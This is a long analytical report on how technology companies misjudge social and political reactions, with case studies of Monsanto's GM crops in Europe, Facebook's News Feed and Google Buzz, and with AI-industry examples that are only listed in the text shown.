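# Why technically oriented AI developers misjudge social and political reactions

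## How to tell that a company misjudged a reaction

A company that builds a new technology has to guess how users, regulators, journalists, campaigners and governments will react to it. Technology companies have often guessed wrong. Biotechnology and social media firms made such mistakes long before artificial intelligence (AI) became a mass product, and leading AI companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also been surprised. Engineers and scientists founded many of these firms, and a popular explanation is that technical people are bad at foreseeing how the public and politicians will react. This may be right, but testing it requires first establishing that a company guessed wrong, which is harder than it looks from the headlines.

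Here, a *misjudgment* is a documented mismatch between the reaction a company expected and the reaction it got. The reaction is usually easy to document because protests, fines and opinion polls are public, but the expectation is harder to document. A bad outcome such as a boycott or a cancelled product does not count on its own, because the company may have expected it.

A company misjudges a reaction only if it also holds a false *second-order belief*, which is a belief about what another group thinks. Developers often think better of a technology than the public does, but this *view gap* involves no mistake as long as the developers know about it. For example, a carmaker may correctly believe that its vehicle is safe but wrongly expect regulators to agree.

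People in a company disagree about how the public will react, so the expectation that matters is that of the people with the authority to decide. If a junior engineer predicted outrage in a memo and no executive read it, the executives still misjudged the reaction, and the interesting question is why the memo never reached them.

### Calculated risk and indifference

Suppose three companies each switch a private setting to public without asking their users, and all three get the same flood of complaints. Managers at the first company thought users would be pleased. Managers at the second expected two weeks of complaints and decided that the extra traffic was worth it. At the third, nobody raised the question of how users would react. Only the first company misjudged the reaction. The second took a *calculated risk*, and the third was indifferent.

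Misjudgment, calculated risk and indifference look the same to outsiders. A calculated risk tends to leave records, such as a prepared statement, a legal budget or a line in a planning document about expected complaints. Indifference leaves almost none, so a lack of records could mean that the company did not care or that its managers assumed, without writing it down, that all would be well. A *reversal*, in which a company withdraws or amends a decision after the reaction to it, is some evidence of misjudgment, since a company that had already accepted the likely reaction would seem to have little reason to retreat within days. The evidence is weak, though, because a company can also deliberately push as far as it can and step back when it meets resistance.

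A company's decision can be both a calculated risk and a misjudgment. Executives may expect objections and go ahead anyway, but be wrong about how large the objections will be or who will make them. The *2019 Addendum* to the political scientist David Collier's article on process tracing, a method for testing explanations of a single case, discusses Zaks's argument that rival explanations do not always exclude one another.

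### Grades of evidence

Process tracing also classifies evidence by its strength. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, describes a "smoking gun" test as one that strongly supports an explanation if the explanation passes, and weakens it without ruling it out if it fails. An internal forecast of a warm welcome, dated before the launch, is a smoking gun for misjudgment. Its absence proves little, since most companies never publish such forecasts. Evidence that the executives in charge had read and believed an accurate prediction of the backlash would be more decisive, because it would rule out misjudgment. BetterEvaluation notes that a single piece of evidence rarely confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

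Internal documents from before the decision (emails, launch plans, forecasts, minutes) are the best evidence of what a company expected, because the writers did not yet know the outcome. But people often write launch memos to win a superior's approval, so the memos may be more optimistic than the writers were. Court records are the next best evidence. Litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents, and witnesses testify under oath, but lawyers choose which documents to put before the court, and the testimony comes after the event. Independent investigations rank slightly lower. Investigators may read thousands of messages and interview dozens of employees, but outsiders see only what the final report quotes, and the company often chose and paid the investigators.

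An executive's own admission is weaker evidence than any of these. It carries some weight because admitting an error is damaging, but "we did not see this coming" is also an excuse. Benoit (1997), in *Image Repair Discourse and Crisis Communication*, sorted a company's possible responses to a crisis into five strategies: denial, evasion of responsibility, reducing the offensiveness of the act, corrective action, and "mortification" (confessing and asking forgiveness). Evasion of responsibility includes pleading good intentions and pleading a lack of information. An executive who claims to have been surprised can make both pleas at once, and they are much less damaging than admitting that the company expected the reaction and went ahead.

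A public apology is even weaker evidence of what anyone had expected. Benoit advises companies at fault to admit it promptly, partly because that is right and partly because denying a true accusation can backfire. In his theory, the audience's belief that the company is to blame matters more than whether it is. *Rethinking Crisis Response* (2025) likewise treats the corporate apology as a crafted, defensive genre. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran a field experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers whose trips had run late. According to Quartz's *Economists figured out the best way for Uber to say sorry*, riders who arrived 10 to 15 minutes late got one of eight responses, which paired three wordings of apology, or none, with a $5 coupon or no coupon. Apologies with a coupon worked best, and some apologies did worse than silence.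 A company that adjusts its apologies based on such tests may still be sincere, but the wording is a poor guide to what its managers thought beforehand.

Second-hand reports of surprise are the weakest evidence that a company misjudged a reaction. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, quotes a report by the news site Axios that executives at several leading AI labs "were surprised by the negative opinions" of AI. Axios didn't name the executives or connect their surprise to a particular decision. Harrison Dupré also collects on-the-record remarks, but they are about other things. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, called the backlash "extremely hurtful", which expresses displeasure but doesn't show what reaction he had expected. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that public uptake felt "sort of surprisingly slow", which implies that he had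 expected faster adoption but doesn't show whether he had expected hostility.

### Hindsight bias

Documents from the time are better evidence than later statements, mainly because of *hindsight bias*. People who know an outcome tend to think that it was foreseeable, which changes what they think they would have predicted. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) gave the classic demonstration in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975. He gave students in Israel a short passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how probable each of four endings was. Students who did not learn the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, compared with 57.2 percent among students whose passage ended by reporting a British victory. False endings had the same effect. Across all the events he used, reporting an ending raised the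 probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The shift was almost as large when he asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending.

In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

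Both findings apply to a corporate blunder. Critics who know about the backlash will think it was obvious beforehand and will read every internal doubt as a plain warning. Fischhoff cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in her study of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Executives will probably also remember expecting the trouble more than they did. This bias therefore doesn't explain why an executive would still report surprise, though surprise is also a convenient excuse.

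FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, but the other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) still treats the bias as a form of overconfidence that can make past events seem unsurprising. Even if the effect is smaller than Fischhoff found, early documents would still be preferable to executives' later accounts, because executives also have reputations to protect.

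### The deficit model

People who look back on a misjudgment are prone to hindsight bias. The misjudgment itself can come from the *deficit model*, the belief that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge and that information will win them over. Managers who believe this will expect opposition to fade as the public learns more, and will plan an information campaign when they might have changed the product instead.

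Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave a recent example in November 2026, after American elections had exposed public hostility to AI and its data centers. "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits," he told Axios. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* replies that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can appreciate the benefits, and are still unhappy. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Americans' familiarity with AI and their dislike of it have risen together over time, but a national trend cannot show that learning about AI turned any individual against it.

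The deficit model has some empirical support. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analyzed a survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found that people who knew more about science viewed it more favorably in every country except Morocco. The link was weak, with a person one standard deviation higher in science literacy scoring only about 0.16 of a standard deviation higher in attitude. The measure of literacy was also crude, with three questions, one of which asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. The pattern can also disappear or reverse on contested subjects. Sturgis and colleagues cite work in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels saw more risk in them, and other work in which knowledge made no difference, or a negative one, among conservatives and religious people. A company that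 relies on information to overcome a political objection is therefore counting on a small average effect in the cases where it is least dependable.

Scientists still seem drawn to the model. According to *Scientists’ deficit perception of the public*, the communication researchers Dudo and Besley found that scientists' main aims in public engagement were to inform people and to defend science from misinformation, while building trust ranked among the lowest.

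### Fischhoff's stages

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes the stages through which technical experts learn to talk to the public about risk. At each stage they hope that one strategy will be enough, and Fischhoff introduces each strategy with the words "All we have to do is".

The experts begin by trying to get the numbers right. They make the technology as safe as they reasonably can and see nothing to discuss. This often works because most risks attract no attention, but if one does, the earlier silence looks suspicious. Next they tell people the numbers, much as the analysts produced them, and come across as out of touch. Then they explain what the numbers mean, which requires research into what listeners already believe and which facts would affect their choices. Even then, experts and laypeople can agree on how many deaths a technology causes in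 an average year and still disagree about its "risk", possibly because laypeople give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe. More data will not settle a disagreement about how much catastrophes should count.

The fourth strategy is to show people that they have accepted similar risks before. Fischhoff thinks this is disingenuous and unpopular, since people reasonably accept large risks for large benefits and refuse small risks that bring them nothing. One manual for chemical plant managers included a table of risk comparisons, with repeated warnings that using it could severely damage their credibility. Next, the experts try to show that the technology is a good deal by estimating benefits and considering compensation. Schmidt's complaint about marketing applies to this stage. Then they learn to treat people nicely. Respect matters, but delivering weak content smoothly makes things worse.

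The experts make the public their partners only at the seventh stage. Laypeople may know things that analysts do not, such as what they eat and breathe, or whether an official evacuation plan would work where they live, and asking them early lets their concerns shape the analysis. The eighth and last stage is "All of the above", because the later strategies build on the earlier ones without replacing them.

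Fischhoff called this history speculative, and it is one practitioner's account of a field, without measurements. It describes how experts communicate, so it can suggest how an error arose but cannot prove that a particular company misread anyone. Fischhoff expected each new industry to repeat the sequence if its people were too isolated to know that others had faced the same task, or too headstrong to ask for help. He did not think good communication should prevent every conflict, because sometimes people are getting a bad deal. The best he hoped for was "fewer, but better conflicts".

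### Four questions and eight cases

The same four questions apply to every case.

1. What did the company expect, and on what basis? The basis might be a survey, *insider testing* (trying a product on the company's own staff or selected testers before release), or a *proxy metric*, meaning a measurable quantity such as clicks that stands in for the thing that matters. It might be nothing more than the executives' own taste.
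2. Who reacted, and why? Managers can read their users correctly and misread a regulator. The stated objection may also differ from the real one. Fischhoff observed that people who feel shabbily treated often argue about risk because mere resentment has no legal standing.
3. Had anyone inside warned? A warning that the decision makers read and understood points to calculated risk, and one that never reached them points to a fault in the organization. *Policy staff*, the employees who deal with governments, regulators and the press, are a natural source of such warnings. Hindsight bias calls for some caution here, since somebody in a large company probably doubts almost every launch.
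4. What did the company do next? It may reverse the decision, apologize, explain itself or carry on. If managers answer an objection with more information, they are probably relying on the deficit model.

Four of the cases date from 2023 or earlier: Monsanto's genetically modified crops in Europe from 1996 to 1999; Facebook's News Feed in 2006 together with Google Buzz in 2010; Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for child abuse images; and the driverless-car company Cruise's dealings with regulators after an accident in October 2023. The other four concern AI in 2025 and 2026: three product decisions at OpenAI; the dispute involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon; the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models; and the AI industry's experience with data centers and state AI laws.

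This report uses these eight cases because each has some record of what the company expected, though the quality of that record varies widely. The critics also range from ordinary users to security researchers, regulators and national governments, so the cases can show whether companies misread some audiences and not others. All eight were already known as failures, so they can show how misjudgments happen but not how often.

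## Monsanto's genetically modified crops in Europe, 1996 to 1999

For most of the twentieth century Monsanto, a company based in St. Louis, made industrial chemicals, including plastics and the defoliant Agent Orange. One of its best sellers was Roundup, a herbicide that kills crops as well as weeds. In 1996 Monsanto began selling Roundup Ready seeds, which its scientists had genetically modified so that the plants would survive the spray. Farmers who planted Roundup Ready soybeans could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds, but the crop offered shoppers no visible benefit.

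Robert Shapiro, who became Monsanto's chief executive in 1995, spun off the chemical business and, according to Specter (2000), *The Pharmageddon Riddle*, spent eight billion dollars expanding the company's position in genetically modified (GM) crops. He thought these crops would reduce pesticide use and feed a growing population. Shapiro was a lawyer by training and had once taught urban affairs, so the case does not quite fit the popular picture of engineers misjudging politics.

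### Why Monsanto expected Europe to follow the United States

American regulators approved the seeds and American farmers bought them quickly. By 1999 half of the American soybean crop was genetically modified. Europe looked like the next market.

Kate Fish, Monsanto's vice-president for public policy, had founded an environmental group before she joined the company in 1996. The journalist Michael Skapinker reported that she later told a conference it had not occurred to her or her colleagues that European environmentalists would be anything but enthusiastic about the crops. "When you spend time in the labs, you get comfortable with it," she said. Some of Monsanto's European staff warned that there were "some issues", but headquarters treated the warnings as "fringe signals". If her account is right, managers heard an accurate prediction and did not believe it, so they misjudged the reaction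 rather than knowingly risking it. However, hindsight may have made her remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

The expectation had some basis. Since 1990 the European Union (EU) had required companies to get approval before releasing or selling GM organisms, and both industry and the European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped these rules would prevent opposition. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), an EU-funded study known as PABE, found hardly any public debate about GM food in Britain at the end of 1996. Two British supermarkets were selling a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. But in their funding proposal, written that winter, the PABE researchers suggested that Europeans might be quiet because they felt powerless, not because they approved.

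Around the spring of 1999, according to Vidal (1999) in The Guardian, Shapiro was still predicting that "eventually, scientific proof should win over reluctant and skeptical consumers", a clear statement of the deficit model.

### Unlabelled soy in the year of mad cow disease

In March 1996 a scandal broke over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, which turned out to be false. That year the European Commission authorized imports of Monsanto's soy, and the first cargoes from the United States arrived in November.

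American suppliers had mixed the modified beans with conventional ones, so European food companies could not tell which they were buying. Greenpeace tried to block shipments and asked why consumers had no choice about eating the new soy. The French newspaper Libération ran a front-page warning about "mad soya". EU rules did not require labels on food made from this soy until November 1997, a year after it started to arrive. Most British shoppers did not know it was in their food.

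The tomato paste was also genetically modified, but shoppers could see that it was and choose not to buy it. The comparison is loose because the paste went on sale before the controversy began, but it suggests that Europeans were not simply averse to modified food.

### The 1998 advertising campaign

In June 1998 Monsanto launched a £1 million advertising campaign in the British press. *Counter Spun* (Monbiot, 1998), a hostile newspaper column, quotes the campaign's stated aim as "to encourage a positive understanding of food biotechnology". Monsanto also hired Stan Greenberg, who had polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to track opinion. Greenberg reported the results in an October memo, which Greenpeace obtained and publicized in November. Monsanto confirmed that the memo was genuine.

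*Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reports that the share of Britons who called GM foods unacceptable rose from 35 percent in 1997 to 44 percent just before the summer campaign and 51 percent after it. The trade news service BioWorld puts the starting figure at 38 percent, in October 1997, and reports that the share with extremely negative views rose from 20 percent to a third. The pollster, Greenberg, wrote that "we keep thinking that we have reached the low point". This is some of the best evidence in the case because it was written at the time and shows that his team repeatedly made the same wrong forecast. However, Shapiro may have expected something else.

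The campaign clearly failed to stop the slide in public opinion, but the figures do not prove that the advertisements drove people away. Other criticism of GM food in 1998 may have contributed. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai told British television viewers that a GM vegetable had shown potentially harmful effects in animal tests, and Prince Charles attacked GM food twice that year.

The strategy may have worked on its intended audience, which Greenberg called Britain's "elite networks". He found that support was growing among members of parliament and civil servants, and 70 percent of the members of parliament he surveyed reacted positively to GM foods. Targeting these groups would have made sense if the government had been going to decide the matter, but supermarkets were about to decide it first.

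Greenberg's team interviewed managers at six large British food retailers in late September 1998. The managers were angry, and one complained that Monsanto's approach amounted to telling the public "Here it is, lump it". According to the extracts in edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, they thought Monsanto had left them to win people over, and they were now open to a moratorium. Monsanto had understood politicians fairly well but misjudged the companies between it and the public.

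### Supermarkets and governments

The supermarket chain Iceland announced in 1998 that its own-brand products would no longer contain GM ingredients. British newspapers began covering the subject intensively in February 1999 and continued for months. Huge numbers of customers telephoned supermarkets, and by mid-July three major chains had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand goods and then stopped selling any products that contained them. Most other big British food sellers followed. Just before Christmas, the caterer at Monsanto's British headquarters banned GM food from the staff cafeteria.

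In June 1996 France was the only EU country ready to vote for a GM maize made by Novartis, Monsanto's Swiss competitor. At a meeting of environment ministers on June 24 and 25, 1999, France joined Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Their *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999) cites "the need to restore public and market confidence". The five countries had enough votes to stop any application.

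People called the halt in European approvals of genetically modified crops a *de facto* moratorium because no law imposed it. Marris and colleagues date the last approval before the halt to April 1998, while the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* dates it to October of that year. Approvals resumed only after 2003.

Monsanto's American customers felt the effects. American corn exports to the EU reportedly fell by 96 percent in a year, and some American farmers went back to conventional seed. Monsanto's shares fell by 35 percent in the year to autumn 1999, while the wider market rose by 30 percent.

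### Shapiro's address to Greenpeace

In early summer 1999 Shapiro invited Gordon Conway, an agricultural ecologist who headed the Rockefeller Foundation, to speak to Monsanto's board. Rockefeller had put more than $100 million into public research on GM crops, and the company considered Conway an ally. According to Vidal, Conway lectured the directors for over an hour. "Admit that you do not have all the answers," he told them. He also urged them to give up the "Terminator", a technology for making plants produce sterile seeds, because poor farmers depend on saving seed for the next planting. That October Shapiro wrote to Conway that Monsanto would not pursue it. Monsanto gave up little by reversing its position, since the technology did not yet exist and the company had never completed its purchase of the firm that shared the patent.

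In the same week, Shapiro addressed a Greenpeace business conference in London by video link. "We have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded," he said, as quoted in *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (Maclean's, 1999). He said that people had seen the company's confidence in biotechnology as arrogance and condescension, and that the company had too often forgotten to listen. He conceded nothing about the crops themselves, and said farmers could not meet the world's demand for food without biotechnology.

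Some critics thought Monsanto's contrition was insincere. Kingsnorth (1999), in *Bob's Box of Tricks*, called it the company's "newest public relations ploy". Shapiro gave them some reason for this suspicion that autumn, when he also told Specter that the controversy had "nothing to do with biotechnology" and was about power, because opponents wanted a veto over new technologies. He could have regretted his tone and still believed this, but he does not sound as if his critics had persuaded him.

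His other remarks are better evidence of what he had expected. In December 1999, just after Monsanto had agreed to a merger that would end its independence, he told Kilman and Burton (1999) of The Wall Street Journal that the company had "naively thought" that everyone else would look at the information and reach the same conclusion. Former colleagues told the reporters that he had surrounded himself with fellow enthusiasts, known inside the company as Friends of Bob, who seldom challenged his views. His claim of naivety agrees with his own prediction about scientific proof, with Fish's account and with the Greenberg memo, although it was also a convenient claim for an executive in trouble.

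Monsanto may not have been so surprised by the backlash. Greenpeace argued in a briefing, *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say "No!" to Genetically Engineered Products*, that the industry could hardly have been surprised, because published polls had long shown public concern. In a 1996 European survey, 74 percent of people wanted labels on GM food. In a 2012 Spencer Stuart interview, *Seeding the Future*, Shapiro said that some of the backlash had been unsurprising and that Europe was never the most critical market commercially, because what mattered most was whether North and South America would accept the technology. That sounds like a calculated risk. But he also recalled that the company's careful monitoring had found that few alarming stories changed how anybody felt, while Greenberg's surveys had shown British rejection rising by 13 points or more in a year. Shapiro may have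 been thinking of American opinion, but the 1998 memo is better evidence of British opinion.

### What the PABE researchers found

Marris and colleagues studied what ordinary Europeans thought about GM food and what the people running the debate believed the public thought. Starting in autumn 1998, they held 55 focus groups, 11 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They also interviewed officials, scientists, company staff and campaigners, and attended their meetings. The study directly tested these second-order beliefs, and the researchers found ten common ones they called "myths".

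The most common belief was that people objected out of ignorance. The evidence most often cited for it was a 1999 EU survey question, which asked whether ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Thirty-five percent of Europeans got this right, 35 percent got it wrong and 30 percent did not know. The researchers often heard officials and company staff say that 70 percent of the public believed the false statement, which is twice the real figure. Focus group participants knew little genetics and readily admitted it, but their objections rarely depended on genetics. They based their objections above all on how companies and regulators had behaved before, and also on everyday knowledge, for instance that bees fly from field to field and that people don't always follow rules.

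Many officials also blamed BSE for destroying a trust that had existed until then. Participants did bring up BSE, but as one of many typical examples of how institutions behave. They assumed that any new technology would have unforeseen effects and distrusted experts who denied it, but they did not demand "zero risk". The other seven beliefs were not supported either.

| What officials and industry believed | What participants said |
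|---|---|
| People are either for or against GM crops | Most were ambivalent, and often gave arguments on both sides |
| People accept GM medicines because they benefit personally | They also thought medicines better tested and regulated, and had doubts about growing new drugs in crops |
| Europeans are selfish towards poor countries | They liked the aim of feeding the poor but doubted that companies would pursue it |
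| People want labels so as to choose for themselves | They also wanted to boycott companies, and to be able to trace any harm |
| People wrongly think that only GM food is unnatural | They called pesticides and some conventional breeding unnatural too |
| Objections are ethical or political and have nothing to do with risk | Many ethical objections concerned how experts had assessed the risks |
| Sensational media coverage manipulates the public | Participants' arguments hardly changed between 1998 and 1999, while coverage soared in Britain and France |

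The study's focus groups were small and did not represent a population, and the researchers admitted that they had simplified the officials' views to sharpen the contrast. They had also suspected from the start that powerlessness was part of the problem, so some findings confirmed what they already thought. Most importantly, the fieldwork began almost two years after the first soy arrived, so it cannot show what anyone at Monsanto believed in 1996. It does show that Monsanto's mistake was widespread, because environmental and consumer campaigners held many of the same beliefs and some chose tactics based on them.

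### Why assurances of safety did not answer the objections

The participants kept asking why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit, who had decided, why nobody had told them and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Telling them that regulators had found it safe answered none of these questions, and a shopper who believed it could still resent having had no choice.

The assurance also depended on people already having the trust it was meant to create. Greenberg's team found in focus groups that telling people British food safety agencies had approved the seed reduced support for it. Someone who thinks regulators failed to keep beef safe learns from such a statement only that the same people are in charge.

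Uncertainty made the question of need more pressing. If every new technology has some effects that nobody can predict, it is reasonable to ask what one gets in return for accepting them, and the benefit of Roundup Ready soy, cheaper weed control, went to farmers rather than consumers. The economist Michael Lipton, who supported GM crops, told Specter that Monsanto would not have had such problems if it had started with a cholesterol-free egg. Electricity is a fantastic invention, he said, but consumers would not have seen the point if the first two products had been the electric chair and the cattle prod. Monsanto started with a seed that suited farmers, then went through several of Fischhoff's stages in public, explaining the numbers and the benefits to people who had other questions.

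In November 2000, Hendrik Verfaillie, who ran Monsanto after its merger, said the company had missed issues of ethics, choice and trust, and had carried on in "trust me" mode when the public expected "show me" (Vidal, 2000).

### Right on the science, wrong on the politics?

Monsanto's defenders can argue that it was right about safety, which mattered most. The EU had authorized the soy. When the United States challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, it noted in a statement carried by Times Higher Education that the EU had never rejected a biotech product submitted for approval. The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium was illegal. It also held that six countries' bans on particular crops were "not based on risk assessments", according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, published by the Global Farmer Network, a group that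 favors the crops. The ruling concerned delay and procedure, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

Susan McCouch, a rice specialist at Cornell University, told Specter that people had genetically modified every crop they eat through centuries of selection. Some of the most alarming findings proved less worrying after further study. In a 1999 laboratory experiment at Cornell, 44 percent of monarch butterfly larvae died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from an insect-resistant corn, but several other studies showed that the pollen thins out within about three meters of a cornfield. But the geneticist Steve Jones objected that a gene can act differently in a new species, and in 1995 the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had stopped work on a soybean with a Brazil nut gene after tests suggested that it could harm people with nut allergies. The soybean case supports both critics and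 defenders of the technology, because the danger was real and testing detected it.

Conway thought the technology was good but the company's conduct was not. The Independent printed part of his speech to the board under the headline *GM foods can help the Third World* (1999). If he was right, Monsanto and the public disagreed about safety, Monsanto had the stronger argument, and its mistake was to expect that argument to be decisive. The PABE participants would have objected to separating the technology from the conduct so cleanly, because they thought that what experts chose to study, and how much ignorance they would admit to, were part of the science.

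Monsanto's later promises dealt with some of this. In the "New Monsanto Pledge" of November 2000, set out in SeedQuest's *Monsanto Chief Executive outlines commitments on new agricultural technologies* (2000), the company promised to publish safety data, consult outsiders and avoid sterile seeds. It also said it intended to launch new GM commodity crops in the United States only after the United States and Japan had approved them, and that it hoped to add Europe once the EU had a working approval system. Roundup Ready soy would have passed the European test too, since the Commission had authorized it before the first ships arrived. The retailers were angry that modified and conventional crops had been mixed, and Monsanto did not promise in the pledge to keep the two apart.

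## Facebook's News Feed in 2006 and Google Buzz in 2010

Monsanto had never dealt directly with the shoppers it misjudged, but Facebook in 2006 and Google in 2010 misjudged their own users, whose online activity they could see in detail. Each company found a new way to display personal information it already held, and users protested strongly within days. Facebook kept its feature almost unchanged and prospered, while Google came under a regulator's supervision for twenty years.

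### News Feed

In September 2006 Facebook was a two-year-old social network with almost 10 million members, many of them American students. Before News Feed, members had to visit friends' profile pages one at a time to see what they were doing. News Feed gathered friends' actions, such as new photos, posts on one another's profiles and changes in relationship status, into one list on each member's home page. Each profile also had a companion feature, Mini-Feed, that listed that member's recent actions. Both features showed people only information they could already have found.

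Facebook switched on both features on September 5 without advance notice. At an anniversary discussion covered in Ingram (2016), *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*, founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg recalled, "We all loved it internally," and said "we expected people to be really excited". He was speaking ten years later, but *Lessons From the Facebook Riots*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2006), had described him at the time as "completely stunned".

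Ben Parr, a Northwestern University student, started a protest group on Facebook. It had 284,000 members by September 6, according to Teller in The Harvard Crimson, and more than 745,000 by the morning of September 8, according to Time magazine. That was about 7 percent of all Facebook members, three days after the launch. A Georgetown student's rival group, "I love the new Facebook", had 61 members when The Hoya (2006), the university's newspaper, reported on it.

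These numbers probably overstate the anger. Time pointed out that joining the group took less than a minute. News Feed also showed people which groups their friends had joined, so it probably helped the group gain members.

### Zuckerberg's two responses

Zuckerberg titled his first reply "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." The Vindicator's *Facebook now facing controversy* reported that he agreed "stalking isn't cool" but reminded members that they could already control who saw their information. InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* reported that Facebook's employees were frustrated that the protest concerned nothing new. The reply followed the deficit model, since it assumed that members would stop objecting once they understood that the feed revealed no secrets.

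The members had a point, though, because News Feed had removed the effort of finding things out. Before September 5, a casual acquaintance would have learned about a breakup only by visiting a member's profile. Afterward, the breakup appeared on the acquaintance's home page with the time attached. According to Center Centre's *Learning from the Facebook Mini-Feed Disaster*, Facebook's designers had assumed that people mostly added real friends and were surprised that members had added dozens of mild acquaintances.

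The second reply came on September 8, in an open letter reproduced in Coturnix (2006), *Facebook Eating Crow*. "We really messed this one up," Zuckerberg wrote. He said Facebook had explained the features badly and had done even worse at giving people control over them. In a press release the same day, Facebook (2006) announced a new privacy page. Members could now stop the feeds from reporting when they:

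- removed information from their profile or removed their relationship status
- wrote on someone's wall or a discussion board, or commented on a note or photo
- added a friend
- left a group or network.

Users could also hide the times of their actions in Mini-Feed. The reversal was limited, because friends could still find the same information by visiting a profile, and nobody could opt out of receiving News Feed. Zuckerberg told The Amherst Student, in *Facebook's feeds cause privacy concerns*, "We think it's a good product, and we're not taking it down."

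Some employees wanted to take News Feed down. Zuckerberg kept it because internal data showed people spending more time on Facebook, according to the journalist Steven Levy, whose history of the company The Daily Beast summarized in *Mark Zuckerberg's Private Notebook Shows Fixation on Illusion of Privacy*. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* reported that page views, flat all year, had risen by more than 40 percent in a month, according to the web-traffic company Alexa. But students return to college in September, the number of separate visitors had fallen slightly from August, and people who logged in to protest also generated page views. Time spent, a proxy metric, was good evidence that members were not leaving but weaker evidence that they approved of the feature.

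### How Buzz exposed private relationships

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its email service Gmail, on February 9, 2010. Facebook by then had 400 million members, and a new network is of little use to people who have no connections on it. Google tried to solve this problem by working out each user's connections from their email. On Facebook, both people had to confirm a friendship before it became public, but Buzz did not ask either of them. It worked as follows:

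1. People who opened Gmail saw an announcement with two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox".
2. Google had already filled in lists of people for each user to follow, and of people who would follow that user, based on whom the user emailed and chatted with most.
3. These lists were public by default. Other Gmail users could read them, and if the user had a Google profile, search engines could index them too.
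4. News coverage had explained where the lists came from, so anyone who read one could work out whom its owner wrote to most often.

Clicking "Nah" did not reliably keep people out of Buzz. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says in *In re Google Buzz* that both buttons activated the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, later alleged more narrowly that Google had enrolled some people in certain features after they clicked "Nah".

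Buzz's lists of names could reveal sensitive relationships, even though it did not publish the text of anyone's emails. A boss might discover that an employee had been writing to a rival company with vacancies, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Google tweaks Buzz social hub after privacy woes* (2010). The lists could also identify a journalist's confidential source or a therapist's patients. The writer Evgeny Morozov, quoted in CircleID's *Google Buzzkill*, warned that the Iranian or Chinese government could search Buzz for activists' unknown contacts.

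The best-known complaint about Buzz came from a blogger who used the name Harriet Jacobs and whose third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband. In a post that Geek Feminism excerpted in *Who you speak to and where you are* (2010), she wrote that Google had automatically let her frequent contacts see her comments in Google Reader, its service for following news and blogs. She had shared those comments mainly with her boyfriend, from whom she had never hidden her location or workplace.

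News Feed had made visible information easier to find, whereas Buzz published information that only the user and Google had known. Google had mistakenly treated the number of emails as a measure of friendship. The journalist Suw Charman-Anderson, whom Willison (2010) quotes, explained that her email contacts were mostly people with whom she had some professional relationship, and that her best friends rarely emailed her.

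### Why 20,000 testers missed it

Bradley Horowitz, the Google vice-president in charge of Buzz, said a week after the launch that the outcome was "not something I would have wished for or predicted", as quoted in Boulton (2010), *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*. Todd Jackson, the product manager, told the BBC that feedback from 20,000 Google employees "isn't quite the same" as releasing the product to Gmail users. Kobie's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* reports that Jackson called many users "rightfully upset". The Buzz team had not used Google's Trusted Testers program, which gave employees' friends and families early access to new products. According to CircleID, which cites the BBC, the team skipped the usual trials to launch quickly.

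These admissions are better evidence than most executives' statements, because Horowitz and Jackson made them within days and the admissions reflected badly on their own team. They don't show whether anyone at Google had raised the problem and been overruled.

Google tested Buzz on 20,000 of its own staff, who almost certainly included some people with a violent former partner or a secret job application. But inside Google, a follower list would have consisted largely of colleagues, and people rarely mind their colleagues knowing that they email each other. If this is right, employees could have used Buzz for months without encountering the danger. Adding more employees would not have revealed it, but a few hundred outsiders with doctors, landlords and ex-husbands in their inboxes might have. Employees also know how a product works and where its settings are, and they have more reason than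 outsiders to trust the company.

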